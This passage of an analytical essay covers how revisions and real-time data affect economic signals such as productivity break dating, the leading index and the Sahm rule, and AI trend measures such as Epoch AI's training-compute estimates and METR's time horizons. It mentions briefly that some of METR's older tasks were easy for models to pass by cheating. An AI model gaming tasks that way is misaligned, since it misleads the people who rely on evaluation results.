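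A standard approximation shows why. For a sudden change in average growth, the 95% range for the date extends about

11 · σ² / δ²

periods on each side of the estimate. Here σ is the standard deviation of growth from period to period and δ is the size of the change. For the whole business sector outside farming, σ is nearly 4 percentage points at an annual rate, and δ is about 1.6. The range is then about 69 quarters, or 17 years, either way. This is too pessimistic for the 1990s, because productivity growth had become calmer, but a σ of 2.5 would still give nearly seven years.

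The length of the sample does not appear in the formula. Casini and Perron (2018) review the theory behind this result in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. More data improve the estimates of growth before and after a break, but only observations near the break help to date it, so later data cannot make the exact date certain.

### A model that would have seen it sooner

The same noise limits how quickly anyone can detect a break. Suppose the old growth rate is known exactly and quarterly errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Average growth over 25 quarters then has a standard error of 0.8 points, so it takes more than six years of data for a change of 1.6 points to equal twice its standard error.

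James Kahn and Robert Rich of the New York Fed tried to shorten the wait by using more than one series. Economic theory implies that output, pay and consumer spending, each divided by hours worked, should share a long-run trend. In Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, each series i follows

Q(i, t) = γ(i)·X(t) + λ(i)·x(t) + z(i, t)

where X is the shared trend, x is the business cycle and z is movement peculiar to one series. A fourth series, hours worked, helps to identify the cycle. The trend grows at one of two rates, which they estimate at 2.9% and 1.3% a year. The output is a probability, for each quarter, that the economy is in the faster regime.

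They then ran the model on the data available each August from 1993, except in 1996, when the switch to chain weighting interrupted the series. Up to 1997, the ten-year productivity forecast hardly changed. It rose noticeably in 1998 and again in 1999, to roughly the level where it remained until 2006. With all the data to 2006, the model dates the return to fast growth to 1997, so the first sign came one year late and a firm signal two years late. Kahn and Rich's earlier paper, *Tracking the New Economy* (2003), reported that productivity data alone would not have been enough.

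This is much better than the forecasters managed, but Kahn and Rich built the model after the event. Using vintages keeps revised figures out of the test but cannot remove what Kahn and Rich already knew, such as that the pace had changed twice since the war and that a model with two regimes would describe those changes.

The date also depends on the study. In 2003, Kahn and Rich dated the switch to the mid-1990s, but in later work they dated it to 1997. Anderson and Kliesen see growth rising before 1995.

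From mid-2005 the model gave a signal in the other direction, as slow growth in pay raised the probability of a return to the low-growth regime. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) then revised pay growth upwards, the probability fell below 5%, and Kahn and Rich described the episode in 2006 as a brief false alarm. Five years later they ran the model again, and *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) estimates that slow growth returned in 2004.

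The "false alarm" had come about a year after the date they later accepted for the change. It may have been luck, since the pay figures behind it did not survive revision. But anyone scoring the model would have counted the signal as an error in 2006 and as a fairly prompt detection in 2011. The score depends on the data vintage used to define the truth as well as the vintage given to the model.

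### A leading index that improved after the fact

Recessions offer more breaks to test than productivity does. The US index of leading economic indicators combines monthly series that tend to turn before the economy, such as new orders, building permits and share prices. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, noticed that earlier evaluations, in which the index appeared to have a good record, had used its revised form, even when they tested forecasts outside the period used to fit the equation.

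They reran the forecasts using the index values available at the time, re-estimating the equation as each month's data arrived. The index substantially improved forecasts of industrial production when they used revised data, but the improvement disappeared when they used the 1970s and 1980s data as originally published.

Revisions to the component data explain only part of the difference. The first release of the index each month left out components whose data had not yet arrived. The Commerce Department, which then compiled the index, also sometimes changed its composition and weights and recalculated it for past decades. In 1975, for example, it replaced components measured in current dollars with inflation-adjusted ones. High inflation had kept the old index up as the 1973–75 recession began. The new index gave a better warning of that recession, but it was not available until 1975.

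If twenty candidate series are all worthless, each might have a one-in-two chance of falling before any given recession. After four recessions, a particular series has a one-in-sixteen chance of a perfect record, but the chance that at least one of the twenty has a perfect record is about 72%. If a committee then builds its index around that series, the index will appear to have predicted all four recessions but will have only a one-in-two chance of predicting the fifth.

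Real components are better than coin tosses because economists choose series with a plausible reason to lead the economy, but the bias is in the same direction. Choosing weights to fit past recessions adds to the bias. An AI index whose past scores change whenever its tests are reweighted needs the same kind of replay before anyone can judge its signals.

### Rules that do work in real time

Diebold and Rudebusch's result does not show that every indicator fails, or that the same index fails in every period. *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) reports that the leading index helped predict industrial production one to six months ahead over 1989–2009, using only data available at the time. Some analysts had missed this because they mixed vintages, combining the real-time index with final figures for past production that no forecaster had when forecasting. A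 careless historical test can therefore make a useful signal look useless, as well as the reverse.

Recognising a recession already under way is easier than predicting one. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) sets the official dates, often long after the fact. In December 1992, it announced that a recession had ended in March 1991. In *A comparison of the real-time performance of business cycle dating methods*, a 2005 working paper published in a journal in 2008, Chauvet and Piger tested whether formal rules could date recessions faster without making mistakes.

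They assembled the unrevised figures for employment, industrial production, manufacturing and trade sales, and personal income. One rule identified peaks and troughs directly in these series. The other used a statistical model, related to Kahn and Rich's, to estimate the probability that all four were in a shared recession. To avoid reacting to a single bad month, it signaled a recession only after the probability had been above 80% for three months in a row.

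Over about thirty years, both rules identified the NBER's turning points accurately, with no false calls. Both rules, especially the statistical model, identified the ends of recessions considerably sooner than the NBER announced them. Their lead was much smaller for the beginnings of recessions. Only four recessions began in those years, so the record is short.

The three-month requirement deliberately trades speed for reliability. In *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points*, Chauvet and James Hamilton also used data as first released, and found that waiting for one more quarter of output growth, or one more month of the monthly indicators, lowered the risk of misclassifying a turning point. A wait of a few months works for recessions because the fall in activity is large and shows up in several series at once. A small change in a trend's slope would take much longer to detect.

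Hamilton (2010), in *Calling Recessions in Real Time*, distinguishes simulated real-time analysis, which replays old data vintages, from publishing a model's calls as events unfold. Only live publication rules out hindsight in the model's design. Chauvet has done this on a web page of *real time probabilities of recession*.

### The Sahm rule

The Sahm rule, the best-known recent recession signal, has had a live test. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed it in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.50 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months.

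Sahm designed the rule to be robust to revisions. BLS revises the unemployment rate once a year, in January, when it updates the seasonal adjustment for recent years. FRED publishes both a real-time and a latest-vintage version of the indicator, and the two are usually close. However, Sahm chose the threshold using past recessions, which partly explains its excellent record before 2019.

The Sahm rule triggered in early August 2024, when BLS published the July figures. Unemployment had been 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3% in May, June and July, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average of the preceding year was 3.60%, so the reading was 0.53. Revising one of the three months down by a tenth of a point would have lowered the reading to exactly 0.50.

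No recession followed. The real-time reading was back at 0.43 in October and November 2024 and had fallen to 0.27 by February 2025, according to FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* (2025). Data revisions did not cause the false signal, which many economists attributed to immigration. Immigration had increased the number of people looking for work, which raises unemployment even when employers are not cutting jobs. The rule cannot distinguish such a rise from one caused by job cuts.

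The rule nearly triggered a second time in late 2025. Unemployment rose to 4.6% in November, and Magyar Hírlap's *Nő a munkanélküliség, nő a recesszió esélye* (2025) reported that Moody's Analytics put the reading at 0.43. Another month at 4.6% would have brought the rule to its threshold. Mark Zandi, the firm's chief economist, worried that this time the reading might understate how weak hiring was, because tighter immigration policy could be keeping unemployment down by reducing the number of workers.

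Analysts could also choose among variants of the rule. Mint's *How to interpret the pain at the edge of America's labour market* describes one based on unemployment among black Americans and people aged 16 to 24. Excluding the pandemic, it signalled the last few recessions a month or two before the standard rule did, and it crossed the recession threshold in August 2025. But choosing a variant after the recessions have happened can produce that kind of lead. Mint also noted that unemployment had risen much less among other vulnerable groups, and that government job cuts explained part of the rise among black workers.

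By October 2026 the unemployment rate was down to 4.1%, lower than when the rule triggered in 2024, and employers had added 165,000 jobs that month. Roberts (2026) reports these figures in *Quality Over Quantity*, an investment commentary, but is not reassured by them. He points out that only 49.0% of the working-age population had full-time jobs, compared with 50.6% in 2019, and argues that companies are keeping staff they would normally dismiss. If he is right, layoffs and unemployment would rise later than usual in a downturn, and a rule calibrated on earlier recessions would trigger late.

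## Epoch AI's model database and the growth rate of training compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and write large totals in shorthand, so 8.4e23 means 8.4 × 10²³. Epoch AI records it for models going back to 1950, and much of the writing about the growth of AI training runs uses its database.

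AI developers often publish nothing about compute, so Epoch AI's staff estimate it from outside the companies and revise the estimates when they find better evidence. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, by contrast, can collect output data from firms, surveys and tax returns. Epoch AI updates its downloadable file daily, and anyone who wants an older version has to find a copy that someone saved.

### Which models enter the database

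According to *Inclusion*, a page of Epoch AI's documentation, a model can enter the database if it learns from data, was actually trained, and reliable documents show that it exists. These rules allow the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first learning machines, but exclude theoretical work on similar systems, however influential.

Staff then mark some entries as notable. Besides meeting the thresholds for citations, users or cost, a model can qualify by beating the best existing result on a recognised benchmark, by its place in the history of the field, or because staff judge it as important as other notable models. The cost threshold is $1 million in 2023 prices or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is higher. If that model is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 at an estimated cost of $490 million, the threshold would be $4.9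 million. A revised estimate for one very expensive model could therefore change which other models count as notable.

Coverage is uneven. In June 2026 the database held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. Most of the early ones came from textbooks and reviews, which tend to cover systems that later proved important. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, staff prefer to enter the one that used the most compute.

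Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the data fields, reports that 1,429 of 3,731 models (38%) have no compute figure. Epoch AI's charting tool leaves out models without an estimate, so a growth rate read from the chart describes only the models whose compute someone could estimate.

### How Epoch AI estimates compute

For Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, the database notes contain two independent calculations. One counts operations. Passing a token (a word or part of a word) through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, which makes six in total. With 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens:

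6 × 7e10 × 2e12 = 8.4e23 FLOP

The other calculation starts from the hardware. Meta reported 1,720,320 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s, whose peak speed is about 312 trillion operations a second. Chips in large training runs wait for data much of the time, so Epoch AI assumed that they reached 40% of that speed:

1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12e14 × 0.40 = 7.7e23 FLOP

The two results differ by about 9%. Epoch AI's *Estimation* recommends counting operations where possible, because utilisation, the share of peak speed that the hardware reaches, is usually a guess. It tends to be between 30% and 50% in large runs. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020, Epoch AI assumed 30% and got 8.1e21 FLOP. Assuming 50% would have given 1.35e22.

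When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI tries to infer the training compute from test scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. It did this for a list of the largest models in 2025, using the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested the method on held-out models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6e24 FLOP, against a true value of 1.0e24.

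Each entry also has a confidence label, which stands for a 90% range. If compute grows by 4.4 times a year, the ranges correspond to these amounts of progress:

| Label | 90% range, either way | Equivalent in time at 4.4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 9 months |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 19 months |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | 28 months |

MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on a single chip, but its developers did not report the number format, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. Epoch therefore rates the estimate "Likely". It rates the GPT-4 estimate "Speculative" because that figure relies on second-hand reports about OpenAI's hardware. Independent errors of this size mostly cancel in a trend through hundreds of models. They cancel much less when many estimates come from the same fitted curve, or when the trend depends on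 only a handful of top models.

### Two estimates that changed

In June 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 1e25 FLOP. A year later, *Power & grid demand*, a third-party page about US data centres, listed the largest training runs from Epoch AI's file. Its total of 3,545 models matches Epoch AI's documentation for 13 June 2026, so the copy almost certainly dates from that month. The page rounds compute to the nearest tenth of a power of ten, so its figures are within about 12% of Epoch AI's.

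| Model | June 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4e25 | about 4.0e26 | 6.2 times higher |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6e26 | about 3.2e26 | about 30% lower |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 5.2e25 | about 5.0e25 | within rounding |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0e25 | about 5.0e25 | none |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5e26 | not in the list | – |

The revised estimate for GPT-4.5 changes how fast OpenAI's training compute appears to have grown. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2.1e25 FLOP. Between that model and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, OpenAI's largest training run grew by about 1.8 times a year using the older GPT-4.5 figure and 4.5 times a year using the newer one. An analyst in the summer of 2025 could therefore have reported a sharp slowdown at OpenAI, while an analyst a year later would have found the company on the long-run trend.

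The old value was inferred from test scores. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-4.5 as a very large model with disappointing results, and inferring size from scores will underestimate such a model. Epoch AI later found better evidence while analysing OpenAI's spending. It estimated from satellite images and other sources that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 30% utilisation, that gives 9e25 to 4e26 FLOP. The 2025 figure is below this range and the 2026 figure is at its upper end, so the new value could also be revised down.

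The satellite evidence was news in the economists' sense, but part of the revision was predictable. Anyone who knew that the estimate was based on scores, and that the scores were poor for the model's size, could have guessed the direction of the revision. Under Mankiw and Shapiro's test, the predictable part counts as noise.

The reason for the cut to Grok 3's estimate is less obvious. xAI's disclosures could plausibly mean that it trained the model for three months on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, which comes to 3.1e26 FLOP, close to the newer figure. Both revisions fall within the ranges a careful reader would have allowed.

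Claude Opus 4 is a different case. At 1.5e26, it should rank fourth in the 2026 list, ahead of GPT-5 at about 6e25, but it is missing. Epoch AI may have withdrawn the figure, which it had labelled speculative, or never moved it from the table into the main file. The website might also have filtered it out.

### Grok 4 and the slide

Grok 4 is the largest training run in the database, at about 5e26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still described it that way in September 2026. xAI has not published the total, so Epoch AI estimated it from what it knew of Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled that up. This gave 246 million H100-hours. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

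At the launch, xAI showed a slide comparing the training of its successive models. In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, Palazzolo highlighted the claim that Grok 4 had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good attempts at tasks, and it follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Because the Grok 3 figure is unpublished, the ratio doesn't give a total, and the estimate needs a further assumption about how compute for reinforcement learning compares with compute for pre-training.

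Suppose pre-training took 3e26 FLOP and a slide shows that reinforcement learning used just as much compute. If "as much" means operations, the total is 6e26. If it means chip time, the total is lower, because chips do less useful work per hour while a model is generating its attempts. In its work on research spending, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of both ranges, the total is 4.5e26. At 35% and 5%, the combination that gives the lowest total, it is 3.4e26.

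The chip time and the compute figure are also hard to reconcile. At the H100's usual peak speed of 9.89e14 operations a second, 246 million hours could deliver at most 8.8e26 FLOP. Reaching 5e26 would require 57% utilisation, well above Epoch AI's usual assumptions, unless xAI used a lower-precision number format in which the chips run faster. Epoch AI also based its estimates of Grok 4's electricity use (310 gigawatt-hours) and cost on the chip time, so revising the hours would change both.

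All of this matters mainly because Grok 4 is the last record in the series, and the end points affect the slope of a fitted line more than points in the middle do.

### What "frontier" and "notable" have meant

On its main database page, Epoch AI defined a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute when it was released. This definition was on the page in September 2025, in April 2026 and on 28 July 2026, but by early October 2026 Epoch AI had changed it to the top five. The two definitions in the documentation are therefore an older and a newer one.

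Narrowing the definition from the top ten models to the top five should have shrunk the set, but the number of flagged models rose. *Historical Baseline* (2026), the output of an automated analysis pipeline, counted 123 flagged models in Epoch AI's notable-models file of 2 May 2026, when the page still had the wider definition. The newer field guide counts 138 in the whole database. The files differ slightly in scope, and staff had added models in between, but the most likely explanation is that Epoch AI corrected the wording to match how its staff already used the flag and did not re-sort the models. If so, any analyst who rebuilt the frontier set from the old written definition would have got a different set from the one in the file.

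The flag also depends on compute estimates for other models. A closed model with no compute figure cannot be counted in the top five, so a smaller model takes its place. When an estimate for the closed model is added, the smaller model should lose its flag.

The definition of "notable" has changed more visibly. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, from early 2024, set the citation threshold at 1,000 and did not yet list training cost as a criterion. The current documentation sets the threshold at 5,000, while the FAQ on the main page still gives 1,000. The higher threshold excludes many academic models unless they qualify some other way, and it favours older models, which have had longer to collect citations.

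### Where the old vintages are

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* had three entries, dated June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025. They cover a reorganised layout, clearer field descriptions, the definition of the confidence labels as 90% ranges, and the extension of the documentation to all models. The only change to a calculation was a new formula for the power that older training runs drew. No entry records a change to any model's compute estimate.

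The individual entries are somewhat more useful. Many have notes with the reasoning behind the current number, and the 2024 guide describes an automatic "last modified" stamp. The stamp gives the date of a change but not the old value or the reason. A script also refreshed the citation counts every month, and each refresh may have reset the stamp.

Epoch AI probably has the vintages itself. According to the 2024 guide, another script saved the complete table to the organisation's own storage on the first day of each month. If those backups still exist, they could be used to build an archive like Croushore and Stark's without needing interns to compile the data.

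Outsiders have to rely on copies of the database that others happened to save, and these need checking before use. DataHub, a site that republishes open datasets, has a copy dated 19 March 2026 and lists about 21,600 rows for the full file and 7,400 for notable models, but Epoch AI's database had only around 3,500 models at the time. DataHub's tool probably counted lines of text, and a single entry can run over many lines because it includes a paper's abstract. The data may be fine even though the listed row counts are wrong.

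Our World in Data also republishes Epoch AI's compute series. Stanford University's annual *AI Index* takes its counts of notable models from Epoch AI, so each edition preserves the state of the database at one moment. The 2024 edition, for example, counted 61 notable models from US institutions in 2023. Comparing that figure with the 2023 count in a later edition would show how much the count was revised, although the citation threshold may have changed between the two editions.

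The totals alone don't show which additions are new releases and which are backfill. Epoch AI had over 800 notable models when it launched its data hub in 2024. The May 2026 file had 1,011, and the newer field guide has 1,128. Some of the additions must be backfill. In autumn 2023, Epoch AI was planning to add 1,000 more systems, and its staff had just reviewed existing entries for models they should have marked as notable.

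### Doubling times from 2018 to 2026

OpenAI published the first widely quoted growth rate for training compute in 2018. In *AI and Compute*, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez plotted 15 well-known results, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the game-playing systems of 2017, and found that compute in the largest runs was doubling every 3.4 months. The post originally gave the figure as 3.5 months. A 2019 addendum included earlier results and identified a break in the trend at 2012, before which compute had doubled about every two years.

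Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that training compute was no longer following OpenAI's trend of doubling every 3.4 months, and a simple calculation supports him. AlphaGo Zero, the largest system on OpenAI's chart, used roughly 1.6e23 FLOP in 2017. GPT-3 came out 31 months later. On the trend, it should have used more than 500 times as much compute, but it used 3.1e23 FLOP, about twice as much. New models were enough to change the trend, without any revision of old entries.

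Epoch AI's database began as the dataset for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), in which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues analysed 123 milestone models. They found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the others and whose compute doubled roughly every ten months.

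The estimated post-2012 growth rate fell by almost half, with the doubling time rising from 3.4 months to six, for several reasons. The sample grew eightfold, and most of the models added from 2012–17 were less spectacular than the ones OpenAI had chosen. The new data also covered four more years of releases. Sevilla and colleagues made a methodological choice to start the fast period in 2010 rather than 2012. The staged refit from the first section would show how much each change contributed.

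In 2024 Sevilla and Edu Roldán updated the analysis with three times as much data and concluded that training compute was growing by 4 to 5 times a year. They got similar rates for notable models, for the ten largest models at each date, for large language models, and for the top models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. These results are hard to reconcile with a separate group of giant models whose compute doubles only every ten months. The larger sample still showed the 2010 break in the trend, but not the one in late 2015.

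Later estimates have stayed close to this range. An investor report by BOND, using Epoch AI's data from May 2025, gives growth of 360% a year over fifteen years, a factor of 4.6, in a chart that includes only language models. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010 for notable models of all kinds. A year later it estimated 5 times a year since 2020 for frontier language models, with a 90% range of 4 to 6.

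| Estimate | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 selected results | 2012–17 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 123 milestone models | before 2010 | 1.5× | 20 months |
| | | 2010–22 | about 4× | 6 months |
| | largest models only | from late 2015 | about 2.3× | 10 months |
| Sevilla and Roldán, 2024 | several samples | recent years | 4–5× | 5–6 months |
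| BOND, May 2025 data | language models | fifteen years | 4.6× | 5.5 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | notable models | since 2010 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

The last row is not evidence of an acceleration, because the rate of 4.4 lies within the newer estimate's range and the two estimates cover different models and years.

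The choice of models can matter more than eight years of revisions. *Historical Baseline* fitted the same file of May 2026 in several ways, using only models released since 2018:

| Models included | Number | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models with an estimate | 370 | 6.3× | 4.5 months |
| Largest model per organisation per year | 264 | 6.4× | 4.5 months |
| Ten largest of the preceding year | 113 | 6.0× | 4.7 months |
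| At least 1e23 FLOP | 137 | 2.0× | 12.0 months |

An automated pipeline wrote this analysis, so the decimals deserve little trust, but the low rate in the last row arises because a fixed threshold removes each year's smaller models early on and keeps them in later years. For example, if three models come out each year and compute grows tenfold a year, their compute in powers of ten might be 22, 23 and 24 in year 1, then 23, 24 and 25, then 24, 25 and 26. A threshold of 24 keeps one model from year 1, two from year 2 and all three from year 3. The average exponent then rises from 24 to 24.5 to 25, half as fast as before, and a line through the remaining points shows growth of about 3.2 times a year.

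Epoch AI's file of large-scale models includes only models that meet a training compute threshold of 1e23 FLOP. The file works well for counting these models, but it can mislead users who try to estimate how fast training compute is growing.

### The missing end of the series

Of the 33 models in the June 2025 table, eight had no compute figure. All eight date from 2024 or 2025, and they include OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI was fairly sure that each had used more than 1e25 FLOP, but it couldn't say how much more. Inferring compute from test scores had stopped working for some of them. Reasoning models such as o1 get better scores by computing longer when they answer, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate their training compute.

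As of May 2026, *Historical Baseline* found only two 2026 models with a known compute figure. Both were far below the trend line, which the paper attributes to missing data rather than a slowdown.

These gaps can bias the end of the series in either direction. Obscure models enter the database later than prominent ones, so the newest data initially overrepresent large models, and late additions would pull down the end of a trend fitted to all notable models. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because the developers most likely to withhold details are among those with the largest training runs, while open models with published details tend to be smaller. Secrecy matters far more than the lag for a trend fitted to the largest models, since obscure models seldom belong in that sample. Standard corrections for reporting lags cannot fix the bias from secrecy, because they assume that the missing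 entries will eventually arrive.

From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known training run grew by about 3.9 times a year. If an analyst extends the chart to September 2026 with no new record, growth since GPT-4 drops to about 2.5 times a year. If the trend of 5 times a year had continued from Grok 4, someone would have trained a model with about 3.4e27 FLOP by then. The database would look the same whether no company had done so or one had done so without releasing the details.

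The same uncertainty affected Epoch AI's own forecasts. In 2024 it calculated that the training compute of the top models, growing 4 times a year, would pass 1e26 FLOP before the end of that year. It later identified Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model to do so, which made the forecast slightly early. It then projected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027. The June 2026 list has three, and Claude Opus 4 would be the fourth if its estimate, which no longer appears, were counted.

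What counts as training compute is also changing. Epoch AI uses the term only for a model's final training run, and by that measure GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. A chart of final runs therefore shows OpenAI's compute falling, even though its total spending on research computing, including experiments, was projected to rise by about 80%, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

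## METR's time horizons: a new task suite and a corrected formula

METR's staff run AI models themselves, whereas Epoch AI estimates training compute from outside. They give each model a set of tasks, count its successes and convert the result into a length of time. They revised their published figures twice in early 2026. On 29 January they released Time Horizon 1.1, with new estimates from a larger set of tasks, and on 3 March they corrected an error in the conversion formula. The new tasks made progress since 2023 look faster, and the correction made it look slightly slower.

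### From success rates to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method. The first suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. A longer one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and used the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as each task's length. Where it had no human time for a task, a researcher estimated one.

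Each model tries each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve for each model:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t. Fitting the model gives h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the *50% time horizon*. The slope β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

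The formula is easier to read as odds of success, which are (h/t)^β to 1. If a model has a 60-minute horizon and β is 1, its odds are 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) on a four-hour task. The horizon for any other success rate p is h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β between about 0.8 and 1.

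In a January 2026 post for METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors explained that the horizon measures how much serial human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long a model can work on its own. The author also complained that many people overstate the precision of the estimates.

METR estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. The newest model in their data, OpenAI's o3, lay significantly above the line, so they suspected that growth had sped up in 2024.

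### Time Horizon 1.1

For the new suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human time of 53 others, which brought the total to 228. Some of the old tasks were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to pass by cheating. The main aim was to measure the strongest models better, and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the ranges around the estimates. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

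However, people had completed only five of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, compared with six of the 14 in the old suite. The times for the rest are estimates, so most of the added evidence about long tasks depends on someone's judgment of how long they would take.

METR re-estimated time horizons for 14 of its 33 models. It left out some because they were never near the frontier, others because they were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed a different set-up to use tools. National accountants can recalculate 1965 output under a new definition as long as they have the source data, but nobody outside a company can re-test a model that the company has withdrawn. METR had run o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks, using its old software, before those models became unavailable.

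The figures below are 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Release | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
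| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Every 2023 model in the table fell and every 2025 model rose, which steepens the trend:

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, old | Growth per year, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (stitched) | 3.6× | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6× | 6.9× |
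| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10× | 17× |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid, but 20% is roughly the reduction in doubling time, from 165 to 131 days. The number of doublings per year rose by about 26% (165/131 ≈ 1.26).

Most of the steepening probably came from the older models. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one. The lower estimate for GPT-4 accounts for about four-fifths of the difference. That estimate fell by less than two minutes, but this added as many doublings as raising Opus 4.5's from 289 to 446 minutes would have.

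The full-series doubling time stayed at 196 days because METR fits one straight line to the whole period. Suppose a series stands at 0, 3 and 6 doublings in years 0, 3 and 6. The best-fit line rises by one doubling a year, and it still does if a revision lowers the middle value to 2, because a point exactly in the middle has no effect on the slope. The slope therefore doesn't show that growth in the second half has risen from 1 to 1.33 doublings a year. In METR's case, the GPT-4 models are near the middle of the period, and the only sign of the bend in the full-series result is that the new line fits slightly less well.

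The full series also mixes old and new estimates, since GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 keep their old ones. If the new tasks would have lowered GPT-3.5's estimate as they lowered GPT-4's, the series understates growth between those two models and so exaggerates any later acceleration.

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different underlying trend. It calls this a natural consequence of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria, and considers the new suite better overall. In data revision terms, the re-estimation is partly a change of definition.

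The new doubling time since 2023 falls just inside the old estimate's 95% range of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is the wrong range for the comparison, because it describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the new suite keeps 155 of the old 170.

METR also moved to new testing software, and checked the effect by running five models on the old tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Two of the five models scored significantly better in the old software. On the new tasks, METR ran three models in both systems, and each model's horizon was nearly the same in both, so METR concludes that the software explains only a small part of the revision.

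Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 143 days from models released in 2024. Adding models released through the end of 2025 lowered the estimate to 109 days on the old suite, and switching to the new suite lowered it to 89. On this rough comparison, new models account for 34 days of the fall and revision for 20.

### The regularisation error

METR intended to pick the h and β that made each model's observed results most likely. Until 3 March 2026, as METR explained in a later post, its code instead maximised

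C · Σ w · [S · log p + (1 − S) · log(1 − p)] − β²

The sum runs over tasks. S is the model's observed success rate on a task, p is the rate that the curve predicts, and w is a weight that stops large groups of similar tasks from dominating. The sum is larger when the predictions fit better. The last term penalises steep curves, and a larger C weakens the penalty. METR had set C to 10. Statisticians call this kind of penalty *regularisation*. It can be useful when data are scarce, but METR had no good reason to prefer shallow curves.

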